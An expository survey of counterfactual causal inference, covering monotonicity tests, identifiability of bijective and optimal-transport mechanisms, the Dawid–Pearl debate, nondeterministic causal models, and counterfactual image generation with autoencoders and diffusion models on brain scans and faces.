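Monotonicity has testable consequences. If a drug can cause deaths but not prevent them, the death rate in ordinary life, where some people take it, must lie between the death rates in the two groups of the trial. In Mr A's case, the ordinary rate of 15 per 1,000 lies between the trial rates of 14 and 16, so the data are consistent with monotonicity.

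The drug for resistant patients must save some of those who take it, even though it lowers survival in the trial, where 40 per cent survive without it and 25 per cent with it. Under the doctors' actual prescriptions, 44 per cent survive, which is more than would survive if nobody took the drug.

Passing the test doesn't prove monotonicity. In the two-coin example, half of the patients recover in each group of the trial and in ordinary practice, so Model 2 passes even though its treatment kills everyone who would have recovered without it.

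In a related calculation, American courts have often asked whether the relative risk RR, the rate of a disease among exposed people divided by the rate among unexposed people, is greater than 2. If the two groups are comparable and exposure never prevents the disease, the probability of necessity is exactly 1 − 1/RR, which exceeds one half when RR exceeds 2. Without the second condition, 1 − 1/RR is only a lower bound, so the rule is cautious. At a relative risk of 1.5, for example, the probability that the exposure caused a given case is at least 1/3 but may be well above one half.

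### Assuming that the mechanism can be inverted

For continuous outcomes, researchers often assume that the mechanisms are bijective, so that the evidence determines a single u. But being able to compute u doesn't mean that the mechanism is right.

The worker in the earlier example has no degree and earns 25 per cent more than is typical for non-graduates. If everyone's salary is the typical salary for their group multiplied by e^u, she would have earned $60,000 with a degree, 25 per cent above the typical $48,000. If a degree instead reverses the effect of u, graduates earn their typical salary multiplied by e^(−u). This second mechanism is also bijective, and if u is distributed symmetrically around 0, it produces the same distribution of salaries within each group as the first. But with this mechanism, she would have earned $48,000 / 1.25, or $38,400, with a degree.

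Two bijective models that fit the data may label the exogenous values differently, for instance by percentile in one and by logarithm in the other. *Counterfactual (Non-)identifiability of Learned Structural Causal Models* (2023) states that their counterfactuals still agree if the translation between the labels is the same for all values of the causes. The reversed model breaks this condition because it changes the sign of u only for graduates.

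Nasr-Esfahany, Alizadeh and Shah (2023) prove in *Counterfactual Identifiability of Bijective Causal Models* that data determine the counterfactuals of a bijective mechanism in three causal structures.

- No hidden common cause. The hidden input is independent of whether someone gets a degree, and salary always rises with u (or always falls). The worker then has the same percentile among graduates as among non-graduates.
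- An instrument. Talent may affect both degrees and salaries, but something independent of talent, such as a lottery for university places, also affects who gets a degree and has no other effect on salary. Salary must again always rise or always fall with u.
- A backdoor set. We have measured variables, such as school grades and parental income, that account for all of the connection between degrees and talent. Salary no longer has to rise with u, and the outcome can consist of several numbers.

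Each structure has drawbacks. Talent probably affects who gets a degree, and a randomised trial could test this by comparing the salaries of people who got a degree by chance with those of ordinary graduates. But no trial can show that people would keep the same salary percentile with or without a degree, because a trial gives only the distribution of salaries in each case, and the reversed model matches both distributions.

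The theorem about instruments requires the instrument to have at least as many values as the cause and to influence it strongly. If the instrument is a lottery and the cause is a degree, winning must change the probability of getting the degree by at least some fixed amount for people at every level of u. The condition fails if the most talented people get a degree whether they win or not. Researchers know that the lottery is random because somebody ran it that way, but the data can't fully establish that winning affects salary only through the degree.

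In the third structure, the measured variables must also change the distribution of u substantially. The same mechanism then acts on several different distributions of u in the data, which rules out alternatives such as the reversed one. Nobody can directly verify that grades and income account for the whole connection, because that is a claim about u.

### When the outcome is a list of numbers

The result for the case with no hidden common cause covers outcomes that are single numbers. Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues could not extend it to outcomes with several components, because percentiles apply only to single numbers and we can rotate the hidden variables without changing the data.

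Suppose we measure patients' blood pressure and cholesterol, and each patient has a point u drawn uniformly from a disc. An untreated patient's readings are u plus the untreated averages. In one model, a treated patient's readings are u plus the treated averages. In a second model, the treatment first rotates u by 90 degrees around the disc's center, and the readings are the rotated point plus the treated averages. The rotation doesn't change the distribution of u across patients, so both models predict the same readings for treated patients as a group, but they predict different readings for individuals. With treatment, a patient who has high blood pressure and average cholesterol when untreated would still have relatively high blood pressure in the first model, but would have average blood pressure and high cholesterol in the second.

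De Sousa Ribeiro, Santhirasekaram and Glocker (2025), in *Counterfactual Identifiability via Dynamic Optimal Transport*, replace percentiles with a condition that also works for lists of numbers. Their starting point is a definition of monotonicity for vectors, in which any two exogenous values u₁ and u₂ must satisfy

(f(u₁) − f(u₂)) · (u₁ − u₂) ≥ 0

so that the difference between the outputs never points away from the difference between the inputs. This doesn't exclude rotations by itself, since a turn of 45 degrees satisfies it. They therefore require the mechanism to be the optimal transport map, which turns the distribution of u into the distribution of outcomes while moving the points by the smallest average squared distance. In the example, if the disc has radius 1, a turn of 90 degrees adds 1 to the average squared distance, so the condition selects the model without the turn.

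Under this condition, exactly one mechanism fits the data for a given distribution of u. The theorem also assumes that u is independent of the causes, and that the variables are continuous with densities that stay positive and bounded over a bounded convex region.

The distribution chosen for u can still affect the answer, as De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues discuss. The effect can be calculated for normal distributions, because the optimal map between them has a formula. Suppose two normally distributed readings have variances of 1 and 4 and no correlation in untreated patients, and variances of 2 and a covariance of 1 in treated patients. An untreated patient is one unit above average on the first reading and average on the second. If u is standard normal, the patient's readings with treatment would have been 1.37 and 0.37 units above the treated averages. If u has the same distribution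 as the untreated readings, the figures are 1.33 and 0.24. Both models satisfy the condition and fit the data.

In medicine, the condition means that treatment rearranges patients as little as possible relative to their hidden traits. A drug that acts through different routes in different people could easily violate it. Modellers also have to impose the condition during training, and Vishnubhatla and colleagues point out that they cannot add it afterwards.

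Researchers can't test the condition with patient data, because each patient is either treated or not at any one time. De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues could check their method against true counterfactuals only in controlled scenarios where those were known.

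## Whether there are latent variables to recover

Bounds and identification theorems rest on the assumption that there is a fact about each counterfactual, whether or not data can reveal it. Some statisticians doubt that this fact exists. Suppose I took an aspirin and my headache went away. In an SCM, the actual value of u determines whether the headache would have gone away without the aspirin, so the question has a yes-or-no answer even if nobody can find it.

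### Dawid's objection

In *Causal Inference without Counterfactuals* (2000), the statistician Philip Dawid argued that causal inference should do without counterfactuals. Nobody can observe what would have happened or check the assumptions used to infer it, yet the conclusions may depend on those assumptions. He called the table of each person's outcomes with and without treatment a "metaphysical array", and he called it fatalistic to suppose that both outcomes are fixed before treatment. In his view, choosing a treatment requires only the probability of each outcome under each option.

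Dawid distinguished questions about the effects of a cause (will aspirin help my headache?), which a trial can answer, from questions about the cause of an effect (did aspirin stop my headache?), which need abduction.

Dawid and Senn (2023), in *Personalised Decision-Making without Counterfactuals*, hold that the outcome of a treatment nobody gave makes sense only if the present state of the universe and the laws of physics fix its whole future. Even then, they find it hard to account for a doctor's free decision whether to treat, or for events after the treatment that affect the patient. In *A Conversation with A. Philip Dawid* (2023), Dawid says that he does not regard the future as determined, particularly when his own actions may affect it.

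In his textbook *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023), Peng Ding accepts half of the objection. A trial can estimate how many people recover with a treatment and how many recover without it, so claims about either number are testable. But no trial can show how many people would recover in both cases, and Ding agrees that claims about this joint distribution are metaphysical. Abduction needs the joint distribution because we can infer something about a person's outcome without treatment from their outcome with it only if we know how the two are related.

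### Pearl's reply

Pearl (2000), in *The Logic of Counterfactuals in Causal Inference*, answered that the pairs of outcomes follow from an ordinary equation, y = f(x, u), where u stands for everything besides x that may influence y. If x and y each have two values, fixing u leaves one of Balke and Pearl's four response functions, each of which is a pair of outcomes, one for each value of x.

Pearl grants that this looks "horridly fatalistic" if u is simply a person's identity. He takes u to include every biological, psychological and other condition that might affect the person's reaction, before or after the treatment. The equation then expresses Pierre-Simon Laplace's view that nature is deterministic and that chance reflects our ignorance. Pearl says only quantum phenomena might conflict with this view.

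The derivation is valid, but it assumes that f exists. Dawid doubts that any list of real conditions, together with the aspirin, determines what happens to the headache. Without such a list, we have nothing to sort into four functions. Pearl has shown that anyone who accepts deterministic equations must also accept the pairs of outcomes, but he has not shown that the equations exist.

Pearl also argues that Dawid's warning about untestable assumptions is either empty or contradictory. If a conclusion affects no decision, an error in it does no harm. If it does affect decisions, we can test it by seeing how those decisions turn out. For example, researchers could follow people whose headaches went away after aspirin and see whether aspirin helps their later headaches more than it helps the average person's.

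This test works only for traits that persist, as Pearl acknowledges. If chance determines relief independently for each headache, the researchers would find that these people respond like everyone else, and would still not know whether the first headache would have gone away without aspirin. Some decisions also can't be checked against a later outcome. A court that awards damages because a drug probably killed a patient never finds out whether he would have lived without it, so an untestable assumption can do harm there.

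Pearl also defends hidden variables more broadly, arguing that science has profited from bold theories about things nobody could observe. Physicists asked about the properties of electrons when electrons were unobservable, and their questions led to new experiments. This is a good reason to allow hidden variables in a model, but each model still needs evidence that its hidden variables exist.

### Chance in a deterministic world

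Beckers (2025) argues in *Causal Counterfactuals Reconsidered* that determinism in physics would not guarantee Pearl's equations. He requires every variable in a model to be realistic, meaning it stands for a property we understand and know to exist.

Suppose the finest possible description of an event has three states, 1, 2 and 3, and an outcome Y always equals the state. A modeller records only Z, which shows whether the state is 1. If it isn't, Z doesn't determine whether Y is 2 or 3. To make the model deterministic, we would have to add a variable W that, together with Z, determines Y. But if the state is 1, then Y = 1 whatever value W has. The different values of W would therefore divide state 1 into finer states, and by assumption there are none.

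The proof assumes that W can take any of its values whatever Z is. We could avoid the problem by recording the state itself instead of Z. Beckers replies that every existing criterion for choosing the right variables presupposes the answer. He adds that many causes, such as inflation or a civil war, have vague boundaries. Nobody has decided which microscopic states count as a civil war, so we can't find the hidden variables behind one by looking more closely.

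### Where the three steps fail

A causal Bayesian network represents chance in its probability tables, and an intervention replaces a variable's table with a fixed value. Balke and Pearl wrote in 1994 that a Bayesian network doesn't contain enough information to evaluate counterfactuals, because several sets of equations fit each network and give different answers. But in the first edition of *Causality* (2000), Pearl wrote that abduction, action and prediction still work on such a network if we apply abduction to its root variables, the ones with no causes in the network.

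In an unpublished 2023 manuscript, Sander Beckers showed that this is wrong. *Intervention and Conditioning in Causal Bayesian Networks* (Galhotra and Halpern, 2024) credits him and gives a short counterexample. U is always 1, and Y = U. If Y = 1, then X is 0 or 1 with probability 1/2 each. If we observe that X = 1 and suppose no change, the probability that X = 1 has to be 1.

Abduction updates U on the observation, but U was already certain to be 1, so its distribution doesn't change. There is no action to perform. Prediction starts from U = 1, gets Y = 1, and reads a probability of 1/2 for X = 1 from the table. The observation shows which value X took, but the procedure keeps information only about U, so it draws X again. In an SCM, a separate exogenous variable would determine X, and abduction would fix that variable's value.

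### One patient, several answers

We can compare the repairs using the example of the drug that works only by lowering blood pressure. As before, pressure falls in 50 per cent of patients who take the drug and 10 per cent of those who don't, and 60 per cent of patients recover if their pressure falls, against 10 per cent if it doesn't. A patient did not take the drug and did not recover. Would he have recovered if he had taken it?

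If the three steps are applied directly to the network, his failure to recover has no effect on the answer, because the network has no exogenous variable to update. The answer is the recovery rate of everyone who takes the drug, 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.35.

One repair replaces the tables with deterministic equations and response-function variables, which gives the range from 0.235 to 0.365 that we found earlier.

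Galhotra and Halpern get a single number by adding the assumption that the tables of different variables are independent, as are the rows within each table. So whether a patient's pressure would fall without the drug is independent of whether it would fall with it. The two tables have four rows in total, each with two possible outcomes, which makes 16 combinations. The probability of each combination is the product of four table entries. The combinations in which the patient fails to recover without the drug have a total probability of 0.85, and the ones among these in which the drug would have cured him have a total of 0.245. The answer is 0.245 / 0.85 = 0.288. Galhotra and Halpern prove that every deterministic model that satisfies their assumptions gives this answer.

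Beckers (2024), in *Nondeterministic Causal Models*, lets the same causes lead to several outcomes instead of converting the network into deterministic equations. If a patient went untreated and died, it can be true both that she might have recovered with treatment and that she might not have, whereas an SCM requires that one of these outcomes was certain. To evaluate a counterfactual, he keeps the actual value of every variable whose causes stay the same, and draws a new value from its table for any variable whose causes change.

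For our patient, we have to consider two cases:

- His pressure did not fall, which has probability 0.81 / 0.85 = 0.953 given that he didn't recover. The drug would have lowered it with probability 0.5, and he would then have recovered with probability 0.6. If the drug had not lowered it, the cause of his recovery would be unchanged, so he would still not have recovered. This gives 0.30.
- His pressure fell anyway, which has probability 0.047. With the drug it would have stayed up with probability 0.5, and he would then have recovered with probability 0.1. This gives 0.05.

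The weighted average is again 0.288. Part of this calculation is still abduction, since we infer his blood pressure from the outcome.

| Method | Had he taken the drug | Had he not taken it (as he did not) |
|---|---|---|
| Three steps on the network itself | 0.35 | 0.15 |
| All deterministic models that fit | 0.235 to 0.365 | 0 |
| Galhotra and Halpern's independence | 0.288 | 0 |
| Beckers's nondeterministic model | 0.288 | 0 |

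The last column gives the probability of recovery if the supposition merely repeats what happened. He did not recover, so it should be 0.

People who allow chance in the equations disagree about whether an outcome might have been different if its causes had been set to the values they actually had. Barbero (2023), in *Axiomatizations of causal reasoning under indeterministic causal laws*, considers a coin that Alice tossed and that landed heads. He allows that if she had tossed it, as she did, it might have landed tails, because an intervention that makes her toss is not the same event as her own decision to toss. Beckers objects that this confuses a counterfactual about the actual toss with a prediction about the next one. They agree that variables the antecedent can't affect keep their actual values. If Bob's coin landed heads on a distant planet, it would still have landed heads if Alice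 had jumped.

In his 2025 paper, Beckers gets the same numbers by giving each row of a table its own variable, which holds the outcome that row would produce, and making these variables independent. He proves that this version agrees with Galhotra and Halpern's, and with his own earlier one on ordinary counterfactuals. He aimed to avoid unrealistic variables, but he concedes that the variables for rows not used in the actual case correspond to nothing real, and that making them independent is a formal way to make them irrelevant. His 2024 version needs no such variables.

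His two versions differ on questions that make the same supposition twice. Suppose a network contains only the drug and recovery, and 35 per cent of people who take the drug recover. The 2025 version gives a probability of 0 that an untreated patient both would and would not have recovered with the drug. The 2024 version treats the two statements as separate predictions and multiplies their probabilities, which gives 0.35 × 0.65, or about 0.23. Beckers leaves open which reading is better.

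### What independence gives up

Beckers presents his approach as a compromise. He points out that in 2000 Dawid himself suggested treating outcomes in different hypothetical worlds as independent once we know all the relevant background conditions. The difficulty is knowing all of these conditions.

In the second case of the calculation above, the patient's blood pressure fell without the drug, yet the assumption gives a 50 per cent chance that it would have stayed up if he had taken it. A doctor would expect such a patient to be more likely than others to respond to the drug, because the same diet or physiology probably affects both outcomes. Galhotra and Halpern say that the assumption can fail in this way when a hidden variable affects several rows of a table.

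The answer also depends on how much detail the network contains. If we leave out blood pressure, 35 per cent of patients recover with the drug and 15 per cent without it, as before, but the independence assumption now gives 0.35 for our patient instead of 0.288. The full network allows some chance that the drug would not have changed his blood pressure, in which case he would still not have recovered. The smaller network cannot represent this possibility. The range from the deterministic models handles the omission better, because it widens to between 0.235 and 0.412 and still contains both 0.288 and 0.35.

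Both papers exclude the shorter network because they require the listed causes of a variable to screen it off from all its other causes. This condition is demanding because a network can fail it by omitting any step between cause and effect that involves chance and could turn out the same whichever value the cause takes.

This kind of error can be large. In the earlier hidden-coin example, a treated patient who died would certainly have died without treatment in one model and certainly have lived in the other. Someone who doesn't know about the coin and assumes independence gets a probability of 1/2, which is wrong in both models.

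The assumption is much safer for systems that people have built and can inspect. Galhotra and Halpern give the examples of software debugging, where engineers have access to the code and its settings, and factories with sensors at every stage. Beckers cites an example from Andrew Gelman and Jonas Mikhaeil in which someone plays Russian roulette with either a six-chamber or a seven-chamber gun, each holding one bullet. If the six-chamber gun kills him, the chance that he would have survived with the seven-chamber gun is 6/7, because the two spins are independent.

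Language models are a less obvious case, because their randomness comes from a deterministic random-number generator. Anyone who has saved the generator's output can replay it, so the hidden variable is real and known. Beckers prefers to treat the generator as an implementation detail and take the model's probabilities at face value. One reason to do so is that two programs can sample from the same probabilities by different methods, and replaying the same random numbers can then give different counterfactual texts. Replaying is still right for anyone who wants to know what this particular program would have written.

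Beckers's approach doesn't cover every system that involves chance, because it assumes that two effects of a common cause are independent once we know the cause. Suppose a cue ball hits two balls, each lined up with a pocket, and we record only whether the collision happened. Seeing the left ball go in changes the probability that the right one did, so the assumption fails. Recording the cue ball's exact momentum would make the two outcomes independent, but as with the three-state example, a suitable variable may not always exist.

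### Counterfactuals in quantum physics

Pearl himself allowed quantum mechanics as an exception. Its standard form gives only probabilities for many measurements, however much we know beforehand. In 1964 the physicist John Bell considered models in which two distant measurements each depend only on their own setting and on a hidden cause they share. He proved that no such model can reproduce all the correlations that quantum mechanics predicts. Abduction therefore has no suitable u to find in an SCM of this form.

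Physicists still ask what a different measurement would have shown. Banerjee, Laverick and Wiseman (2026), in *Counterfactual quantum measurements*, extend a method for answering such questions without hidden variables. The method supposes a change in a measurement setting and keeps fixed certain recorded events that the change can't affect, which they call fixtures. Someone who doesn't know what the fixtures are uses the evidence to update the fixtures' probabilities.

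Suppose Alice and Bob, far apart, each send one of a pair of entangled photons through a polarising filter. The probability that their results agree is cos² of the angle between the filters. Alice's filter is at 0° and Bob's is at 30°. Alice's photon passes, and she doesn't know Bob's result. Since cos² 30° = 0.75, his photon passed with probability 0.75. If Alice had also set her filter to 30°, her result would certainly have matched his, so her photon would have passed with probability 0.75. Without conditioning on her actual result, this probability would be 0.5.

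Banerjee and colleagues apply the method to a light-emitting atom that two observers monitor from different directions. One observer counts photons and asks what she would have recorded if her detector had measured the light's field instead. The calculation uses her actual record to infer what the other observer's detector registered, and it needs no hidden record of the measurement she didn't make.

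## Images: recovering a latent state with a generative model

A brain scan depends on the patient's age, sex and genes, but also on the folds of the cortex, the scanner and the height of the slice. A scan of 192 by 192 pixels has 36,864 brightness values, and no one has written down the equation that turns these hidden circumstances into pixels. To find out what the scan would have looked like if the patient's brain had been smaller, researchers train a neural network to stand in for the missing equation, then try to recover the network's hidden input from the scan.

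### A model in two stages

Vishnubhatla and colleagues split the problem into two stages. The first uses ordinary causal equations over attributes, which in their example are a gene variant, sex, age, brain volume and the volume of the ventricles (the fluid-filled cavities in the centre of the brain). The gene variant, sex and age affect brain volume, while age and brain volume affect ventricle volume. In the second stage, a network generates the scan from all five attributes and a latent state u_x, which represents everything the attributes leave out.

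A counterfactual about brain volume then takes four steps:

1. Read the attributes from the scan and solve each attribute's equation for its exogenous input.
2. Recover u_x from the scan and its attributes.
3. Set brain volume to the new value and recompute the ventricles with their old exogenous input.
4. Render a new scan from the new attributes and the old u_x.

Step 1 is the same kind of calculation as the one for Joe's homework, but step 2 is much harder. If a mechanism has one exogenous number and its output always rises with that number, we can find the number by search. But u_x has thousands of components, so "always rises" has no obvious meaning.

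### Flows and autoencoders

*Deep Structural Causal Models for Tractable Counterfactual Inference* (Pawlowski, Castro and Glocker, 2020) introduced the term "deep structural causal model" for an SCM whose equations contain neural networks. We can use a normalising flow as the image equation and invert it exactly, but each of its steps has to handle as many numbers as the image has pixels, which takes a lot of computation.

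For images, Pawlowski and his co-authors therefore used a variational autoencoder, which consists of two networks. The encoder compresses the image into a short list of numbers, the code z. The decoder turns z and the attributes into an average brightness μ for each pixel. The image is

x = μ(z, attributes) + σε

where σ is a constant and ε holds one residual per pixel. The latent state is the pair (z, ε). The encoder gives a distribution over z, which makes this a case of amortised inference, and subtraction then gives ε. Substituting the same pair into the equation with new attributes gives the counterfactual image:

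x* = x + μ(z, new attributes) − μ(z, old attributes)

Suppose a pixel has brightness 120, and the decoder predicts 110 for the old attributes and 90 for the new ones. The counterfactual pixel has brightness 120 + (90 − 110) = 100. The counterfactual image keeps fine details that the decoder can't reproduce, because the formula starts from the original image.

Pawlowski and his co-authors tested this on Morpho-MNIST, a set of handwritten digits that they altered so that thicker strokes are brighter. Because their program set the thickness and brightness, they could produce the true counterfactual image for any digit. They increased the stroke thickness by 2 units and compared three models by their average error per pixel.

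| Model | Error in reproducing the original | Error against the true counterfactual |
|---|---|---|
| Thickness and brightness don't affect the image | 4.50 | 41.6 |
| Both affect the image, but thickness doesn't affect brightness | 4.26 | 31.8 |
| Full causal diagram | 4.43 | 17.6 |

The three models reproduce the original almost equally well, but their counterfactual errors differ by a factor of more than two. A latent state that reproduces the image therefore doesn't guarantee an accurate counterfactual. The first model leaves the digit unchanged, so its error of 41.6 is the baseline for making no change.

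They also applied the method to real brain scans from the UK Biobank, a large British health study. Raising a person's age made the ventricles slightly larger and the brain smaller, while the folds of the cortex stayed recognisable. Nobody can check such an image against the truth, so Pawlowski and colleagues suggest using a second scan, taken a few years later, as an approximate counterfactual for age. But the second scan also reflects illnesses and other events from the years in between, much as Pearl's coin is tossed again for the next bet.

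### Tests that don't need the true image

Monteiro, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring axiomatic soundness of counterfactual image models*, turned the formal properties of counterfactuals into three tests:

- Effectiveness: change an attribute and let a separate predictor read it from the new image. The prediction should match the request.
- Composition: request the attributes that the image already has. The result should be the original.
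- Reversibility: change an attribute and change it back. If the mechanism is invertible, the result should again be the original.

Researchers have since added others. *Identity preservation* usually means the distance between the original and counterfactual images, often measured with LPIPS, which compares the features a trained network extracts from each and gives 0 if the images are identical. *Benchmarking Counterfactual Image Generation* (2024) adds realism and minimality (whether anything changed besides the requested attribute).

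Monteiro and his colleagues' results on coloured digits show why one test alone is useless.

| Method | Distance after a null change | Correct digit after changing the digit | Distance after changing it back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy the original | 0 | 10.5% | 0 |
| Generate a new image without looking at the original | 19.0 | 97.1% | 19.0 |
| Autoencoder with abduction | 6.0 | 98.7% | 7.7 |

Copying the original image gets a perfect score on two of the tests, and a method with no abduction does well on the third. The tests can also reveal damage that builds up slowly. After ten null changes in a row, the autoencoder's distance from the original had grown to 17.4, close to the 19.0 of a method that doesn't use the original.

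Correlations in the training data cause another kind of error. When each digit mostly had its own range of colours, an autoencoder that changed the digit also changed its colour, and the average colour error rose from 1.3 to 10.7 per cent of the scale. Giving 1 per cent of the digits a random colour and resampling the data so that digit and colour were independent reduced the error to 2.3 per cent. This remedy requires at least a few examples of every combination, which medical data may lack.

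### Hierarchical autoencoders

A single short code can't hold much detail, so *High Fidelity Image Counterfactuals with Probabilistic Causal Models* (De Sousa Ribeiro, Xia and colleagues, 2023) replaces it with many layers of latent variables that describe the image from coarse to fine. Abduction infers the layers in that order and then the pixel residuals.

The more detail the layers contain, the less the decoder relies on the attributes. It can learn to rebuild a smiling face from the latent variables alone, so requesting "not smiling" hardly changes the picture. Monteiro and his colleagues measured this on photographs of celebrities, using a model with 42 latent variables. When they inferred all 42, the distance after a null change was 3.7 and the effectiveness for smiling, an F1 score where 1 is perfect, was 0.848. Inferring only 8 raised effectiveness to 0.933 but also raised the distance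 to 20.9.

In an SCM with independent exogenous variables, u_x contains no information about the smile before we condition on the photograph. If the recovered state encodes the smile itself, abduction has put information into u_x that belongs to the attributes.

De Sousa Ribeiro and his co-authors respond with additional training. They train predictors to estimate each attribute from an image, then adjust the autoencoder until the predictions for its counterfactual images match the requested values. A constraint prevents the model from getting worse at describing the original data. On brain scans, after random changes to the ventricles, the average error in the predicted ventricle volume fell from 3.9 to 1.8 millilitres. But the same predictors guided the training and measured the result, so part of the improvement may come from images that suit the predictors.

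They also acknowledge that the data don't determine the code. If we rotate every code by the same angle and the decoder undoes the rotation, the model's fit and its counterfactuals stay the same. If the angle depends on an attribute, the model still fits the data but gives different counterfactual images, for the same reason as in the example of blood pressure and cholesterol. Letting the distribution of the latent variables depend on the attributes can reduce this ambiguity. The latent variables then become intermediate causes between the attributes and the image, and abduction has to recover the noise behind each layer.

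### Running a diffusion model backwards

A diffusion model learns to predict the random noise that has been added to an image, given the noisy image and its attributes. To generate an image, it starts from pure noise and removes a little at each step. In a version called DDIM, each step is deterministic, so we can also run the steps backward from a photograph to a noise map of the same size.

Rasal, Kori and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Counterfactual Generation with Semantic Abduction*, call this spatial abduction. They run the diffusion steps backwards with the old attributes to get a noise map, then forwards from that map with the new ones. If the network predicted the noise perfectly and the steps were infinitely small, leaving the attributes unchanged would return the original image.

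Diffusion models tend to follow the attributes only weakly, so researchers amplify their effect with guidance. At each step, the network predicts the noise once with the new attributes and once without any, and the model uses

prediction without attributes + ω × (prediction with attributes − prediction without)

If the predictions are 1.0 without attributes and 1.2 with them, a guidance weight of ω = 3 gives 1.6. The backward run used no guidance, so the two directions no longer match, and the image changes even when no attribute does. *Factored Classifier-Free Guidance* (2025) does not evaluate composition because the test is ill-defined under guidance.

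Rasal and his co-authors therefore add a second part to the latent state, a compact code that an encoder computes from the photograph and that stays fixed during all the steps. They call recovering this code semantic abduction, because the code is meant to hold high-level features such as the shape of a face. The table shows the results on Morpho-MNIST. Accuracy is the share of correct digits after the digit is changed, and distance is the average change per pixel after a null change, as a percentage of full brightness.

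| Guidance ω | Spatial only: accuracy | Spatial only: distance | With semantic code: accuracy | With semantic code: distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.3% | 0.6 | 83.0% | 0.1 |
| 1.5 | 99.5% | 2.0 | 97.7% | 0.9 |
| 3 | 99.9% | 3.3 | 99.8% | 2.2 |
| 4.5 | 99.98% | 3.7 | 99.9% | 2.9 |

In both versions, more guidance improves accuracy but does more damage to the original. At ω = 3, the semantic code reduces the damage by a third with almost no loss of accuracy. When glasses were added to or removed from photographs of faces at ω = 2, it reduced the perceptual distance from 0.171 to 0.096, while effectiveness fell from 99.1 to 96.9 per cent.

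A third variant, dynamic abduction, also adjusts the "no attributes" input at every step to keep the guided path close to the backward one. It preserves backgrounds and hairstyles better.

The method is useful for mammograms, where classifiers can learn to associate cancer with the skin markers that radiographers stick on. Rasal and his co-authors used it to generate versions of the images without markers, removing 95 per cent of the triangular markers and 92 per cent of the circular ones. But they concede that several codes may fit an image equally well and lead to different counterfactuals.

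### Abduction and inversion

An autoencoder recovers a code and a residual from a photograph, whereas Rasal's model recovers a noise map, a code and a set of adjusted inputs from the same photograph. Vishnubhatla and colleagues conclude that such states are properties of the models and not of the images. They distinguish two operations:

- Abduction takes an SCM and evidence, and returns the posterior over the SCM's exogenous variables.
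- Inversion takes an image generator and an image, and returns a state from which the generator approximately reproduces the image.

The generator's latent state coincides with the causal model's exogenous variable if the generator is that model's rendering equation. Training the generator as part of the causal model can achieve this, but many researchers now start from a large pretrained text-to-image model. *Causal-Adapter* (2025), for example, recovers a noise map by running such a model backwards. The original training did not make the noise map an exogenous variable of a causal model, so the map may encode the smile or the age that the user wants to change. Such a model also does not meet the optimal-transport condition that would make the mechanism identifiable.

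If the recovered state comes with no guarantee, it may also be unnecessary. Vishnubhatla and his co-authors test this with a technique from image editing that never computes it. The attribute equations still go through abduction, action and prediction as usual. The image then changes gradually, with the help of a flow model, a network that predicts a velocity for each mixture of image and noise. At each step:

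1. Mix the original image with fresh random noise, and let the network predict the velocity for the old attributes.
2. Shift this mixture by the edit made so far, and let the network predict the velocity for the new attributes.
3. Move the image by the difference between the two velocities, averaged over several draws of noise.

If the new attributes equal the old ones, the two velocities are identical and the image doesn't change. The technique therefore satisfies composition exactly, whatever the number of steps. Like the 2020 formula for the autoencoder, it adds differences between predictions to the original image, but it gets all its information about the individual from that image, without needing a code.

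### Brain scans with and without inversion

The main comparison uses scans from ADNI, a public study of ageing and Alzheimer's disease. Vishnubhatla and co-authors took three slices from each of 91 people, 273 cases in all, and asked what each scan would look like with ventricles at the 95th percentile of volume. Both methods used the same trained model, so any difference in results comes from the method. Distances are on the LPIPS scale.

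| | With inversion | Without inversion |
|---|---|---|
| Average increase in ventricle volume | 41.5 ml | 23.6 ml |
| Share of the requested change realised | 82.1% | 46.8% |
| Distance before any change | 0.051 | 0.022 |
| Median distance after the change | 0.149 | 0.062 |
| Distance after undoing the change | 0.4345 | 0.0470 |
| Unstable outputs (distance above 0.30) | 15 of 273 | 0 of 273 |

Inversion makes far more of the requested change, but undoing that change moved its images even further from the originals than the change had. Part of the other method's advantage here comes from making smaller edits, which are easier to undo, and a method that did nothing would score a perfect 0. However, inversion made 1.75 times as much change and left more than nine times the discrepancy, so edit size probably explains only a little of the gap.

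The exactness proof covers the compressed image the model works on, so the 0.022 before any change presumably comes from compressing and decompressing the scan.

None of the 15 unstable cases failed without inversion, so the scans themselves were not too difficult. Wu and Li (2026) argue in *Causal Schrödinger Bridges* that deterministic paths become unstable when a large change takes them through regions with little training data, which may explain these cases. They recommend deterministic steps for abduction but random ones for prediction.

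### Faces on a shared model

Vishnubhatla and his co-authors also compared the methods on 19,962 celebrity portraits from the CelebA dataset. Both methods used Stable Diffusion 3, a pretrained text-to-image model, without changing its weights. For each photograph they reversed one of four attributes. They measured effectiveness by a classifier's F1 score and distance by the LPIPS between the original and the counterfactual.

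| Attribute changed | Effectiveness with inversion | Effectiveness without | Distance with inversion | Distance without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Young | 0.856 | 0.866 | 0.369 | 0.078 |
| Male | 0.937 | 0.927 | 0.464 | 0.124 |
| No beard | 0.522 | 0.215 | 0.351 | 0.055 |
| Bald | 0.405 | 0.039 | 0.397 | 0.049 |

For "young" and "male", the method without inversion is as effective and stays about four to five times closer to the original. It produces much less of the change for beards and almost none for baldness, so its distance there is small only because it left the photographs nearly unchanged.

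The effectiveness ranking reverses on a smaller model that they trained from scratch. When each method used 512 network passes per photograph, the inversion-free method was more effective on all four attributes (0.674 against 0.539 for "young") and closer to the original on three. Giving inversion eight times as many steps brought its images closer to the originals but made it less effective on every attribute. A more accurate inversion apparently preserves more of the attribute that was supposed to change, as inferring all 42 latent variables did in the hierarchical autoencoder.

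### What the scores miss

The model trained from scratch had a defect that did not show up in either score. It produced similar faces for many queries, regardless of who was in the original photograph. These faces had the requested attribute and were no farther from the original than a proper counterfactual.

Measuring effectiveness can't detect such a failure, even in principle. Vishnubhatla and co-authors prove that any two methods that deliver the requested attributes exactly have the same effectiveness, including when one of them replaces every patient with a different person. Measuring distance from the original image helps only up to a point, because the true counterfactual may look quite different, as a face should when it is made thirty years older.

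Even a model that passes the composition and reversibility tests and predicts the correct readings for treated patients as a group can be wrong about individuals. The earlier model, in which a treatment rotates each patient's hidden traits by 90 degrees, is an example. It returns the same readings when a patient's treatment stays the same, and it restores the original readings when the treatment is removed.

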